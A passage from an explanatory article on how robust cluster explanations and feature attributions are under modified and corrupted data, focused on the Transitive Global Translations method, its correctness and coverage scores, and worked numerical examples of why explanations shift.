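# Testing whether cluster explanations and feature attributions hold on modified and corrupted data

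## What cluster explanations and feature attributions are, and what a robustness test changes

Cluster explanations and feature attributions both use measured quantities to describe what an algorithm has done with a dataset. They belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the output of complicated models understandable to people. In a typical case from biology, an analyst has measured the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. The table is too large to read, so the analyst reduces it to two numbers per cell, plots the cells on a plane and sees that they fall into a few separate groups. The analyst then wants to know which genes separate one group from another. *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues, 2020) proposes an algorithm that answers this question.

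An explanation such as "raise gene A by three units and the cells on the left become like the cells on the right" can look convincing on the data it came from, but it may not hold for a new sample of cells, a noisier instrument or a retrained model. A robustness test checks whether the explanation still holds under changes like these.

### The basic terms

Clustering sorts data points into groups of similar points without using labels. For example, a program can group cells by gene activity before anyone knows the cell types. K-means is one of the most common clustering algorithms. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres to keep the total squared distance between the points and their nearest centres small. Each point then belongs to the group of its nearest centre. If the analyst sets k to 3, the algorithm produces three groups of cells even if the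 number of cell types is different.

Dimensionality reduction replaces many features with a few numbers that keep as much of the structure of the data as possible. These numbers are called a representation. Principal component analysis (PCA) computes them as weighted sums of the features. An autoencoder computes them with a neural network that passes the data through a narrow layer and learns to reconstruct the data from that layer's output. For example, thirteen chemical measurements of a wine can be reduced to two numbers, which give one point on a plane.

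A cluster explanation describes which input features distinguish one group of points from another, and how much they change between the groups. It can be a rule. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) gives an example from census data: people in one cluster are between 16 and 35 years old and have an education from middle school to a bachelor's degree. The rule fits 92% of the people in the cluster, and 4% of the people it fits belong to other clusters.

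A feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one output of a model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes it as a list of K numbers for a model with K features. If a lender's model puts an applicant's risk at 0.7 and the average applicant's at 0.4, the attribution might assign 0.25 of the difference to existing debts and 0.05 to age. This list alone is not enough to work out the model's output for a different applicant.

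A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have led to a different output. *[Re] Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (Reijnaers, van de Pavert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rejected borrower who would have received the loan with €422.86 more income per month.

None of these is automatically a causal claim about the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. For example, a high score for gene A is not evidence that altering the gene in a living cell would change the cell's type.

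The terms also overlap. Plumb and colleagues give cluster explanations in counterfactual form: each is a shift that would move one group onto another. An attribution can explain a cluster too. Suppose k-means has placed one centre at (2, 1) and another at (8, 2), and a cell lies at (7, 2), where the coordinates are the activity of genes A and B. The squared distance from the cell to the first centre is 25 + 1 = 26, and to the second it is 1 + 0 = 1. The cell goes to the second group by a margin of 25, of which gene A contributes 24 and gene B contributes 1. The calculation is this simple only because k-means ran on the original features. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) address the harder case where k-means runs on the internal representation of a deep network. They rewrite the clustering as extra layers of the network,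 with exactly the same output, and then trace each assignment back through the layers to the input features.

### Four stages, with room for error at each

The analyst works in four stages: collecting the data, computing a representation, grouping the points, and explaining the groups. Each stage uses the previous stage's output without checking it, so an early fault passes unnoticed into the final explanation.

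Faults in the data are the most familiar problem. If technicians processed half of the cells on a different day with a more sensitive machine, the groups on the plot may reflect the day rather than the biology. An explanation of those groups would then list the genes that the more sensitive machine detects better.

The representation can mislead even when the data are sound. Scholbeck, Funk and Casalicchio (2022), in *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering*, object to explaining clusters through PCA because each axis mixes all the original features and so hides them. PCA results also depend on the units of measurement when the data are unscaled, because features with large numerical ranges dominate the variance. Reijnaers and colleagues found that the first component carried 99.81% of the variance of thirteen measurements in a well-known wine dataset, and they took this as a sign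 that the chemical composition of wine depends on a single underlying variable. More likely, the data were unscaled and the component reflects proline almost alone, since this amino acid's values run from the hundreds to well over a thousand while most of the other measurements are small numbers. Other units would have given a different result.

The clusters also depend on how the points are grouped. Plumb and colleagues chose their clusters by hand, while Reijnaers and colleagues used k-means in their own version of the method. Two people marking clusters on the same plot will draw slightly different boundaries, and k-means will split even a single featureless cloud into as many groups as the analyst requests.

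The last stage can fail because the form of the explanation is too narrow. A method that only adds or subtracts fixed amounts cannot express that incomes in one group are double those in another.

It is hard to tell from an explanation alone whether a fault lies in the model or in the explanation method. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, with a heatmap of the image regions behind a classifier's decision. If the heatmap looks wrong, either the classifier relied on the wrong regions or the explanation method misrepresented a sound classifier. Even a heatmap that looks right is inconclusive, because a flawed classifier and a flawed explanation can together produce a plausible picture. They add that many studies still judge explanations by eye, on a handful of examples.

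### Accuracy to the model, accuracy to the data, and stability

An explanation is accurate to the model if it correctly describes what the representation or model does, and accurate to the data if it correctly describes a pattern in the data or in the process that produced them. An explanation can be accurate to the model but not to the data. Suppose a representation is the sum of two genes, A + B. One group of cells has A = 1 and B = 1, and another has A = 1 and B = 4, so their positions in the representation are 2 and 5. The explanation "raise A by 3" is accurate to the model, because it moves the first group to A = 4 and B = 1, which is also at position 5. It is not accurate to the data, because the two groups have the same value of A and differ only in B.

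Reijnaers and colleagues illustrate the same situation when they describe the method. The shifted group ends up far from its target in the original features but almost on top of it in the representation, which meets the algorithm's criterion for success.

Feature attributions have the same problem. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies Shapley values, a method from game theory for computing attributions. Features join the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and a feature's score is the average change in the model's output when it joins. The calculation needs stand-in values for the features that have not yet joined. The interventional version draws these without regard to the features that have joined, while the observational version draws only values that fit them.

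The choice between interventional and observational Shapley values matters when features are correlated. For example, a model might output three times the value of gene A and ignore gene B, in data where the two genes are always equal and average zero. For a cell in which both are 2, the output is 6. Interventional Shapley values attribute all 6 to gene A because the model uses only that gene. Observational Shapley values attribute 3 to each gene because, in these data, the value of A can be inferred from B.

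Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They tried both on credit risk and on biological discovery, and a different version did better in each. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a drawback of each version. The interventional version feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a cell with A at 2 and B at −1. The observational version needs an estimate of how the features vary together, and errors in that estimate affect the scores.

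Stability, a third property, is how little an explanation changes when someone changes something that should not matter. It does not directly measure how well the explanation matches the model or the data. A program that ignores its input and always prints "gene A, up by three" is perfectly stable, because noise, new samples and retraining don't change its output, but it is accurate only by luck.

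An explanation can also be unstable but accurate to the model. In the example with A + B, "raise A by 3" and "raise B by 3" describe the mapping equally accurately. An algorithm that switched between them from run to run would be unstable but always right about the model, although only the second answer is right about the cells. A stability score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues separate the two in their review, listing fidelity as one quality and continuity and consistency as others.

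### The template of a robustness test

Every robustness test follows roughly the same procedure. The tester chooses a reference explanation, usually the one from the untouched data or, if it is known, the correct one. The tester then changes one stage, keeps the others fixed, recomputes the explanation and measures its distance from the reference. Finally, the tester compares that distance with the variation between reruns in which only the random numbers change.

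Holding the other stages fixed takes some care, because a change in the data tends to affect them too. Scholbeck and colleagues measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the data points, assigning the shuffled points to the original clusters, and counting how many change cluster. If they had clustered the shuffled data again, the clusters themselves would have moved, and the count would have mixed that movement with the effect of shuffling on the assignments. Someone running a robustness test has to make the same choice. Keeping the old mapping and groups tests only the explanation stage, while recomputing everything tests the whole chain, which is closer to practice but reveals little about where a failure began.

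The comparison with plain reruns is easy to leave out, but results can change between reruns even when the data doesn't. An autoencoder starts from random weights, and a variational autoencoder, which Plumb and colleagues used, also draws each point's position from a probability distribution, so the same cell can land in slightly different places. Suppose two reruns on untouched data share eight of their ten highest-ranked genes. If seven of the ten remain after noise is added, the noise has had almost no effect. Without the rerun figure, a reader would attribute the loss of all three genes to the noise.

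Researchers have tried five kinds of changes, and a good explanation should not respond to all of them in the same way.

| Change | Stage altered | What should happen to a good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted change: the tester adds a known difference to the data | Data | It should now include that difference |
| Removal of all signal: the tester destroys every real pattern in the data, or everything the model has learned | Data or model | It should lose its content, or at least stop resembling the reference |
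| Perturbed inputs: noise, recording faults or small worst-case changes | Data | It should stay close to the reference, as long as the model's output does |
| Resampling or retraining | Data sample or representation, and often the grouping | It should stay close to the reference if it describes a general pattern |
| Rebuild by other people | Any stage, often several at once | It should match the original to within the variation between reruns |

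An unchanged explanation is therefore a good result in the last three rows and a failure in the first two. The program that always prints the same gene would pass every stability test in the table but fail if someone planted a change in a different gene.

Retraining complicates a robustness test because it produces a new model. If the new model works differently, an explanation that is accurate to the model should change too, and only an explanation meant to be accurate to the data has reason to stay the same. A tester can't interpret the result without first deciding which kind of accuracy is being tested.

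Other researchers can reproduce a study by rerunning the original code with the original data and trained model, or replicate it by rebuilding at least one part, such as the trained model, the grouping or the code. Reijnaers and colleagues did both for the method of Plumb and colleagues, and Verma, Wagemans and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, published a second replication in the same volume of the journal *ReScience C*.

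### "Modified" and "corrupted" data

The two papers apparently use different words for the same files, which can mislead anyone who reads both. Plumb and colleagues deliberately changed some datasets and call them "modified", never "corrupted". Reijnaers and colleagues report results for "corrupted" versions of the datasets without defining the word. They list these versions among the datasets that Plumb's team provided, and don't describe corrupting any data themselves. Neither paper states outright that the files are the same, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

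Elsewhere in machine learning, corruption usually means damage, such as sensor noise, blurred images, missing entries or mistyped values. With modified data, the tester knows what the explanation should contain and can mark it right or wrong. Data corrupted by noise usually has no new pattern to find, so the test checks whether the old explanation still holds. A good score on the "corrupted" datasets of Reijnaers and colleagues is therefore evidence that the method can find a planted difference, but it doesn't show how well the method works on data from a faulty instrument.

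## How Transitive Global Translations explains the difference between clusters

Plumb and colleagues proposed Transitive Global Translations (TGT), an algorithm for explaining groups of points in a low-dimensional representation. TGT explains the difference between two groups with a vector that has one number for each input feature. Adding this vector to every point in one group (the initial group) should give points that the representation places where the other group (the target group) lies. In housing data, the explanation for every district in the initial group might be "one more room per dwelling and a crime rate lower by five".

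Plumb and colleagues call this a global counterfactual explanation because one change applies to a whole group. Several later methods explain clusters one point at a time. *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) looks for the smallest change that would move a single point into another cluster, and *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026) does this for a version of k-means in which each feature has its own weight. A change made for one point can fit it closely, but a group of a thousand cells would then have a thousand explanations. TGT fits individual points less closely but gives an analyst a single explanation to read for the whole group.

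### The loss, and why it favours few features

TGT finds the vector by minimising a loss, which Reijnaers and colleagues restate in this form:

loss(δ) = ‖r(m + δ) − q‖² + λ‖δ‖₁

Here δ is the explanation, and r maps the input features to the representation. m is the mean of the initial group in the original features, and q is the mean of the target group in the representation. The squared distance is zero when r maps the shifted mean to the target mean. The other term is an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the changes in δ, multiplied by a constant λ.

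Without the penalty, the problem usually has infinitely many solutions. Boston Housing, one of the datasets in the paper, has thirteen features. If a linear mapping reduces them to two coordinates, a shift has to satisfy two equations with thirteen unknowns. Most of the solutions change all thirteen features a little, which makes them too hard to read as a description of how two groups of districts differ. A sparse explanation is much easier to understand because it has few non-zero entries.

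A small example shows how the L1 penalty produces sparsity. Suppose the representation is A + 2B, where A and B are the activities of two genes, and the target group lies 10 units further along. We can reach it by raising A by 10, raising B by 5, or raising A by 2 and B by 4. The L1 norms of these shifts are 10, 5 and 6, so the penalty is lowest when only B changes. A penalty on the squares of the changes would instead be lower for the mixture, at 4 + 16 = 20, than for B alone, at 25.

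The penalty also makes the shift slightly too small. With λ = 2, the loss in this example is lowest when B rises by 4.75, which leaves the group half a unit short of its target. A larger λ gives sparser explanations but leaves the group further from its target.

This form of loss comes from compressed sensing, a signal processing technique for recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, assuming most entries are zero. In TGT, the unknown signal is the difference between two groups in the original features, and the measurements are the coordinates of the gap between them in the representation. The theory guarantees recovery only under conditions that a learned representation may not meet. A linear mapping to two coordinates can't uniquely identify every shift that involves two features, let alone ten. In the A + 2B example, the penalty leads TGT to choose gene B because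 the mapping gives B more weight, and TGT would choose B even if the cells differed only in A.

The loss also does not account for actionability or plausibility, two properties that *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* describes for counterfactuals in general. Actionability means that some features must not change, and plausibility means that the altered point should resemble real data. A TGT explanation can therefore give a cell negative gene activity, which is impossible, if the representation puts the altered cell in the right place.

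### One reference group for all pairs

An analyst with several groups wants an explanation for every pair, but explanations computed separately can contradict one another. Suppose the representation is A + B, where A and B are genes, and three groups lie at positions 2, 5 and 7. Separate runs might return "raise A by 3" to get from 2 to 5, "raise B by 2" to get from 5 to 7, and "raise A by 5" to get from 2 to 7. Each explanation gives the correct mapping, but they are inconsistent with one another because going through the middle group changes both genes while going directly changes only A.

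TGT avoids this by choosing one group as a reference and learning one vector for each of the others. With groups 0, 1 and 2, three genes, and group 0 as the reference, the learned vectors might be:

- δ₁ = (4, 1, 0), which moves group 0 to group 1
- δ₂ = (1, 0, −2), which moves group 0 to group 2

Subtraction gives every other explanation. Moving group 1 to group 0 takes −δ₁ = (−4, −1, 0), and moving group 1 to group 2 takes δ₂ − δ₁ = (−3, −1, −2). The explanations are symmetrical, since reversing the direction only flips the signs. They are also transitive. Going from group 0 to group 2 through group 1 gives (4, 1, 0) + (−3, −1, −2) = (1, 0, −2), the same as going directly.

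All the vectors start at zero. At each step, the algorithm picks two groups at random, computes the shift between them from the current vectors, and adjusts those vectors to lower the loss. For eight groups, seven vectors are enough to explain the differences between all 28 pairs.

Plumb and colleagues compute the adjustment with the gradient of the neural network that produced the representation. Reijnaers and colleagues instead estimate it numerically, by varying the shift slightly and observing how the loss changes. Their version therefore doesn't depend on a particular network and also works with other ways of reducing the data.

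Consistency across pairs of clusters is not evidence that the explanations accurately describe the data. A set of explanations that named the wrong gene throughout would still be symmetrical and transitive.

### Correctness and coverage

After finding a shift, Plumb and colleagues score it with two measures. Correctness is the share of points from the initial group that land near some point of the target group. Coverage is the share of the target group that has a shifted point near it. If I is the initial group and T the target group, and |I| and |T| are their sizes, the formulas are:

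correctness = (1/|I|) × the number of x in I for which some y in T has ‖r(x + δ) − r(y)‖² ≤ ε

coverage = (1/|T|) × the number of y in T for which some x in I has ‖r(x + δ) − r(y)‖² ≤ ε

The threshold ε sets how close points must be to count as near. Reijnaers and colleagues swap the two groups under the summation signs in their formulas. This appears to be a mistake, because their description in words matches the formulas given here.

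The following ten cells show how the scores work. The representation is again A + B, and the explanation is "raise B by 10".

| Initial group (A, B) | Position before the shift | Position after the shift | Target group (A, B) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 11 | (0, 10) | 10 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 11 | (1, 10) | 11 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 12 | (2, 9) | 11 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 13 | (1, 11) | 12 |
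| (1, 2) | 3 | 13 | (1, 15) | 16 |

With ε = 1, every shifted cell lies within 1 of a target cell, so correctness is 5/5 = 1.0. The target cells at 10, 11, 11 and 12 each have a shifted cell within 1, but the shifted cell nearest to the one at 16 is at 13, so coverage is 4/5 = 0.8.

Both correctness and coverage are necessary because either can be high while the other is low. A shift that moved the whole initial group onto one corner of the target group would have perfect correctness but poor coverage. Groups of unequal spread cause a similar mismatch because a translation can't widen or narrow a group.

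Correctness and coverage measure only how accurately an explanation describes the model, so the explanation "raise A by 10" would get the same scores even though the two groups have the same average A.

Moving the target group back by lowering B by 10 gives a correctness of 0.8 and a coverage of 1.0, so the two values swap. Reijnaers and colleagues point out that this always happens when the mapping is linear, so average correctness and average coverage over all pairs of groups are equal. With an autoencoder the averages can differ, because the same shift moves points by different amounts in different parts of the representation.

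The groups stay as the analyst drew them while the points shift. The same is true in *ExDBSCAN* (2026), a method for explaining clusters defined by the density of the data.

### Choosing the threshold

Both scores depend heavily on ε, even when the explanation stays the same. In the table, ε = 0 would require an exact match and lower both scores to 0.6, while ε = 9 would raise both to 1.0.

Plumb and colleagues chose ε so that each group, compared with itself without any shift, had a self-similarity between 0.95 and 1. Presumably a point does not count as its own neighbour, since the result would otherwise always be 1. This choice is meant to ensure that nearly every point has a neighbour in its own group, so that a low score for an explanation reflects a poor shift and not a sparse group. At ε = 1, the target group in the table would fail this check, because its cell at 16 is 4 away from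 the nearest other member, which lowers the self-similarity to 0.8. The missing fifth of the coverage is therefore due more to that cell's distance from the others than to the explanation.

The values of ε were 0.75 for Iris, 1.00 for Heart Disease and 1.50 for Boston Housing. Reijnaers and colleagues took them from the published code because the paper did not list them. They also found that the calibration can detect an ε that is too small but hardly one that is too large, because a larger ε always gives a higher self-similarity. If all the groups fit inside a circle narrower than the threshold, any two of them match without a shift. A score of 0.95 therefore means little unless the reader also knows ε and the distances between the groups. To prevent such matches in their own version, they kept ε between 0 and 2 and scaled each representation to a variance of 10.

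### Shorter explanations and the similarity score

The L1 penalty makes many changes small, but not always exactly zero. The analyst therefore chooses a number k and truncates the vector, keeping the k largest changes in absolute value and setting the rest to zero. With k = 2, the shift (−3, −1, −2) becomes (−3, 0, −2).

Truncation can undo the consistency between pairs. Truncating each earlier shift to a single gene gives (4, 0, 0) from group 0 to group 1 and (−3, 0, 0) from group 1 to group 2. These add up to (1, 0, 0), but the direct shift from group 0 to group 2 becomes (0, 0, −2), which changes a different gene. Truncating δ₁ and δ₂ before subtracting preserves transitivity, but the shift from group 1 to group 2 is then (−4, 0, −2), which uses two genes instead of one.

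Plumb and colleagues also measure whether a short explanation and a longer one use the same features. Their similarity score is the share of the short explanation's total change that falls on features the longer one also uses. Suppose the two-feature explanation is (4, 0, −1, 0) and the three-feature explanation is (3, 2, 0, 1). The short explanation's total change is 4 + 1 = 5. Only the 4 falls on a feature the longer one uses, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8.

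Truncating a single vector to different lengths would always give a similarity of 1, because the two largest changes are also among the three largest. The similarity can fall below 1 only if the vectors come from different training runs. This can happen in the procedure Reijnaers and colleagues describe, because they ran the algorithm five times for each of eleven values of λ between 0 and 5 and chose the best set of vectors separately for each k. A low similarity then means that an analyst who asked for one more feature might get a different explanation of the groups.

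### The difference between means, and averaged Integrated Gradients

The paper's baseline is the difference between group means, which subtracts the initial group's average from the target group's for each feature and ignores the representation. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes comparing means as the common practice for explaining how one dataset differs from another, and writes it as the same kind of operation, x + δ. The baseline is symmetrical and transitive without training, and it can be truncated to k features like a TGT vector.

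With all features included, the difference-between-means baseline is hard to beat on a linear mapping, because adding that difference always moves the initial group's mean exactly onto the target group's. But it can fail when it keeps only the k largest differences. Suppose the representation is still A + B, and the two groups differ on average by 0 in gene A, 10 in gene B and 40 in gene C. With k = 1, the baseline keeps only gene C. The mapping does not depend on C, so the shift does not move the group at all. TGT leaves C's shift at zero, because changing it would add to the penalty without bringing the group closer to its target.

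The baseline's answer is still true of these cells, which do differ most in gene C. Correctness and coverage favour TGT because they measure how closely an explanation matches the model, and TGT optimises that match. But an analyst who only wants to know how the two groups differ in the data may be better off comparing their means.

Plumb and colleagues also tried to build group explanations from Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method for neural networks. The method follows a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained and measures how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. A feature's score is its total change multiplied by the output's average sensitivity to it, and the scores add up to the change in the output. Averaging the scores over the points in a group gives one set of scores for the group, but when Plumb and colleagues tried this,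 the explanations were not consistent.

The method's scores can depend on the route taken between two points. Suppose the output is A × B for two genes, A and B, and take three points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). From (0, 0) to (1, 0) the output stays at 0, so both genes score 0. From (1, 0) to (1, 1) only B changes, and it scores 1. Over the two steps, A scores 0 in total and B scores 1. On the direct route from (0, 0) to (1, 1), A and B rise together and score 0.5 each. Averaging over many points does not generally remove this dependence, so an analyst comparing three groups could find that gene A matters between groups 0 and 2 but not from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2.

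The scores are also in the wrong units for this purpose. A score of 0.5 for gene A is a share of the change in the output, not the amount by which to raise gene A, so we cannot add the scores to a group of cells and check where the cells land.

### Results on clean data

Plumb and colleagues tested TGT on four real datasets, in addition to the synthetic and modified ones they made for other tests. Iris contains flower measurements, Boston Housing describes city districts, and Heart Disease contains patient records. The fourth dataset is much larger and records gene activity in single cells from the retina. They used a variational autoencoder to produce the representation of each dataset.

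They concluded that the explanations describe the model accurately, are relatively sparse and match real patterns in the data. On Iris the coverage was 0.833, so roughly one target flower in six had no shifted flower near it. Reijnaers and colleagues obtained the following averages with their own version of the autoencoder and the algorithm, and describe them as similar to or better than the original results.

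| Dataset | Input features | Groups | Correctness | Coverage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Boston Housing | 13 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Heart Disease | 14 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

These figures are for the longest explanations tried, so they show how well a translation can do when sparsity hardly matters. Accuracy drops when k is too small, because truncation removes part of the movement and leaves the group short of its target or to one side of it. On Boston Housing, with PCA in place of the autoencoder, correctness and coverage were both 0.99 for the longest explanations and 0.908 with five features. Losing eight points of accuracy to make an explanation less than half as long seems reasonable, at least for a human reader.

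Sparse explanations are harder to interpret on the single-cell data, where Plumb and colleagues examined explanations that used 250 genes. That is a small share of the thousands of genes in such a dataset, but far too many to state in a sentence. A biologist would have to rank the genes or look for known families among them. An explanation this long does more to narrow the search for relevant genes than to explain the difference between two groups of cells.

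Heart Disease raises a different problem because some of its features are categories, such as sex or the type of chest pain. A translation can raise the code for chest pain by 0.6, which describes no patient. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, criticise TGT for having no way to handle such features. Their own method gives each category a separate column, adds the shift and then selects the category with the highest value. They prove that the result always amounts to rules of the form "if the pain is of type 1, change it to type 3". A translation that produces an impossible patient can still score perfectly on the representation. With PCA, Reijnaers and colleagues measured a correctness and coverage of 1.00 on Heart Disease.

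Ley and colleagues also object that TGT moves every point by the same distance. In a classifier that approves or rejects loans, a fixed shift has to be long enough for the applicant furthest from approval, so it changes everyone else more than necessary. Ley and colleagues instead use one direction for the whole group and let the distance vary from person to person. Their objection matters less for clusters, where the aim is to move points among those of another group rather than just across a boundary, and a single fixed shift is easier to state.

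## Mathematical reasons why an explanation changes when the data change

An explanation can change completely even when every point stays in its cluster and the model's output hardly changes. This happens because many explanation methods depend on which other cluster is nearest, which coefficient is largest or how steep the model is at one point. A small change in the data can alter any of these abruptly.

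### The nearest competing cluster changes

K-means assigns a point x to the group c whose centre m_c is nearest. The evidence for this group over a rival group k is the difference between two squared distances:

h_k = ‖x − m_k‖² − ‖x − m_c‖²

The evidence is positive if x is closer to its own centre than to the rival's. Expanding both squares cancels the term ‖x‖² and leaves a linear function of x:

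h_k = 2(m_c − m_k)·x + ‖m_k‖² − ‖m_c‖²

This linear form lets Kauffmann and colleagues rewrite k-means as a neural network. One layer computes h_k for every rival, and the next takes the smallest value, because x belongs to group c only if it is closer to m_c than to every other centre. The nearest rival therefore determines the explanation.

Suppose x is at (1, 1), the centre of its own cluster is at (0, 0), and two rival clusters, P and Q, have centres at (4, 0) and (0, 5). The squared distance from x to its own centre is 2. P contains ten points. Adding two faulty records at (16, 0) to P moves its centre from 4 to (10 × 4 + 2 × 16)/12 = 6 on the first feature.

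| Data | Rival centre | Evidence over this rival | From feature 1 | From feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | P at (4, 0) | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Clean | Q at (0, 5) | 17 − 2 = 15 | 0 | 15 |
| With two faulty records | P at (6, 0) | 26 − 2 = 24 | 24 | 0 |
| With two faulty records | Q at (0, 5) | 17 − 2 = 15 | 0 | 15 |

The faulty records change the nearest rival from P to Q, and the feature that accounts for all the evidence changes from feature 1 to feature 2. The point x, its own centre and its assignment stay the same. The switch happens when the centre of P passes 5 on the first feature. Even one faulty record would have been enough, because it moves that centre to 56/11 ≈ 5.09.

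This example assumes that k-means restarts from the old centres and that the ten points lie close together. A fresh start could also change the groups, because the total squared distance is smaller when the groups around (0, 0) and (4, 0) are merged and the two faulty records get their own centre.

Kauffmann and colleagues make the switch less abrupt by sharing the evidence among the rivals, with most of it going to the nearest. Each rival's share is proportional to exp(−βh_k), where the constant β sets how strongly the method favours the nearest rival. With β = 0.1, P's share in the example falls from 67% to 29%, so feature 1 no longer ranks first but stays in the explanation. With β = 1, P has more than 99.9% of the evidence on the clean data and almost none after the change.

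When an explanation has to move a point into another cluster, the point must end up closer to the target centre than to every other centre, so several centres can matter at once. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* examines an earlier method that considers only the point's current centre and the target centre. In 19.4% of 26 million comparisons, the altered point landed outside the target cluster. One dataset supplied most of the comparisons, but the average failure rate across all ten datasets was similar, about 17%. The method never failed on the three datasets with only two clusters, where there is no third centre to consider.

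### Correlated features replace one another

TGT compares two named groups, so a third group can't replace either one in the comparison. But its L1 penalty favours shifts that change few features, so when two features are nearly identical, a change in the data can switch the explanation from one feature to the other.

Plumb and colleagues built a dataset with such a pair for *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*. Feature x₁ helps determine the groups, and x₄ is x₁ plus a little noise. Suppose the representation of these two features is a₁x₁ + a₄x₄, with positive coefficients. As in the earlier example with A + 2B, the penalty is lowest when the whole shift falls on the feature with the larger coefficient, even if the two coefficients are almost equal.

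For example, suppose the groups differ by 1 in both x₁ and x₄, whose coefficients are 0.55 and 0.45. The gap in the representation is 1. Closing this gap takes a change of 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82 in x₁ alone, 1/0.45 ≈ 2.22 in x₄ alone, or a total of 2 if both rise by 1. With a small penalty, the explanation is therefore "raise x₁ by about 1.8". If retraining changes the coefficients to 0.45 and 0.55, the explanation becomes "raise x₄ by about 1.8" and no longer includes x₁.

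The two representations would look almost identical on a plot. They differ by 0.1 × (x₁ − x₄), so if the two features typically differ by 0.05, a typical point moves by 0.005, while the groups are 1 apart. Any two coefficients that add up to 1 give nearly the same plot, so the data hardly determine how the weight is divided. In PCA, the feature with the larger variance gets the larger coefficient. Adding measurement noise to x₁ raises its variance and can make x₁ the explanation, even though the noise has made it a worse measurement.

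In the test by Plumb and colleagues, the explanation between two of the groups changed x₁ by −1.09 and left x₄ unchanged. They concluded that TGT had identified the causal structure of the data. However, the argument above suggests that TGT would have selected x₄ if the autoencoder had given x₄ more weight. A correct answer on one trained network is therefore fairly weak evidence that TGT can distinguish a cause from its copy.

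The difference between group means changes more smoothly, with no sudden switch. If a fraction of the records in a group is wrong, the mean moves by that fraction times the average error. In the k-means example, 2 of the 12 records were too high by 12, so the mean moved by 2. In a group of 1,000 records, two errors of the same size would move it by only 0.024. Errors can still do harm if they are very large.

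For the same pair of groups, the difference between means was −1.02 for x₁ and −1.03 for x₄, so the baseline kept both features. Truncating the baseline to one feature would bring the instability back, because it would keep x₄, the copy, by a margin of 0.01 that a slightly different sample could reverse.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compares this instability with a known limit in compressed sensing. The coherence of a mapping is the largest absolute cosine between the directions in which any two features move a point, so it is high if two features move a point in nearly the same direction. A standard guarantee for recovering a signal with s non-zero entries applies if coherence is below 1/(2s − 1), which is 1/3 for a shift that changes two features. A linear mapping of the thirteen features of Boston Housing to a plane can't meet this limit, because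 at least two of the thirteen directions lie along lines within 180/13 ≈ 13.8 degrees of each other, so the coherence is at least 0.97.

Caraker and colleagues also prove that no ranking of features can meet all three of these conditions when features are correlated:

- It agrees with the attributions of each individual model.
- It is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It ranks every pair of features, without ties.

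To prove this, suppose one trained model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, and another gives k the higher score. A ranking without ties has to place one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is the same for every model, it disagrees with the second model's scores.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the premise that training can produce two models with opposite orders. This is plausible for two near-copies, but it fails if training always gives the same model or has a built-in bias toward one feature. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of many models and reporting a tie between features that the average can't separate. For x₁ and x₄, a tie would describe the data better than either feature alone.

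Lasso, a regression method with the same L1 penalty, often keeps both of two features that are only moderately correlated if each helps to predict the outcome. They are therefore wrong to claim that it always keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group. In the example, TGT drops a feature because the two features affect the representation through a single sum.

### Groups of unequal spread

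Translating a group by a vector δ can't make it wider or narrower. This is also true in the representation when the mapping is linear, r(x) = Ax, because r(x + δ) = Ax + Aδ, so every point moves by the same Aδ. A translation therefore can't make a narrow group cover a wide one, whatever δ is.

Suppose the representation is a single number. The initial group is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the target group is spread evenly from 7 to 13, and two points count as near if they are at most 0.5 apart. Adding 10 moves the initial group to the range from 9 to 11. Every shifted point is inside the target group, so correctness is 1. The shifted points are near only the targets from 8.5 to 11.5, which is half of the target range, so coverage is 0.5. No other shift gives higher coverage. In the opposite direction, subtracting 10 from the target group gives a correctness of 0.5 and a coverage of 1.

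Plumb and colleagues show the same failure with two normally distributed groups, using the original data as the representation. They point out that the failure affects every translation, whether TGT finds it or an analyst computes it by subtracting the group means.

The failure matters for corrupted data because noise usually makes a group wider. If both groups in the example started with a width of 2, a shift of 10 would score 1 on both measures. If noise then spread the target group over the range 7 to 13 without changing its mean, the best shift would still be 10, but coverage would fall to 0.5. So a lower score doesn't always mean that the explanation has changed.

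A more flexible transformation, such as multiplying each value by 3 and adding 10, would match the two groups exactly. If every value in one group is a fixed multiple of a value in the other, a translation is enough after taking logarithms. For example, doubling a value adds log 2 to its logarithm. Coverage for the same groups could therefore be very different depending on whether the analyst takes logarithms.

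### Curvature and kinks in the model

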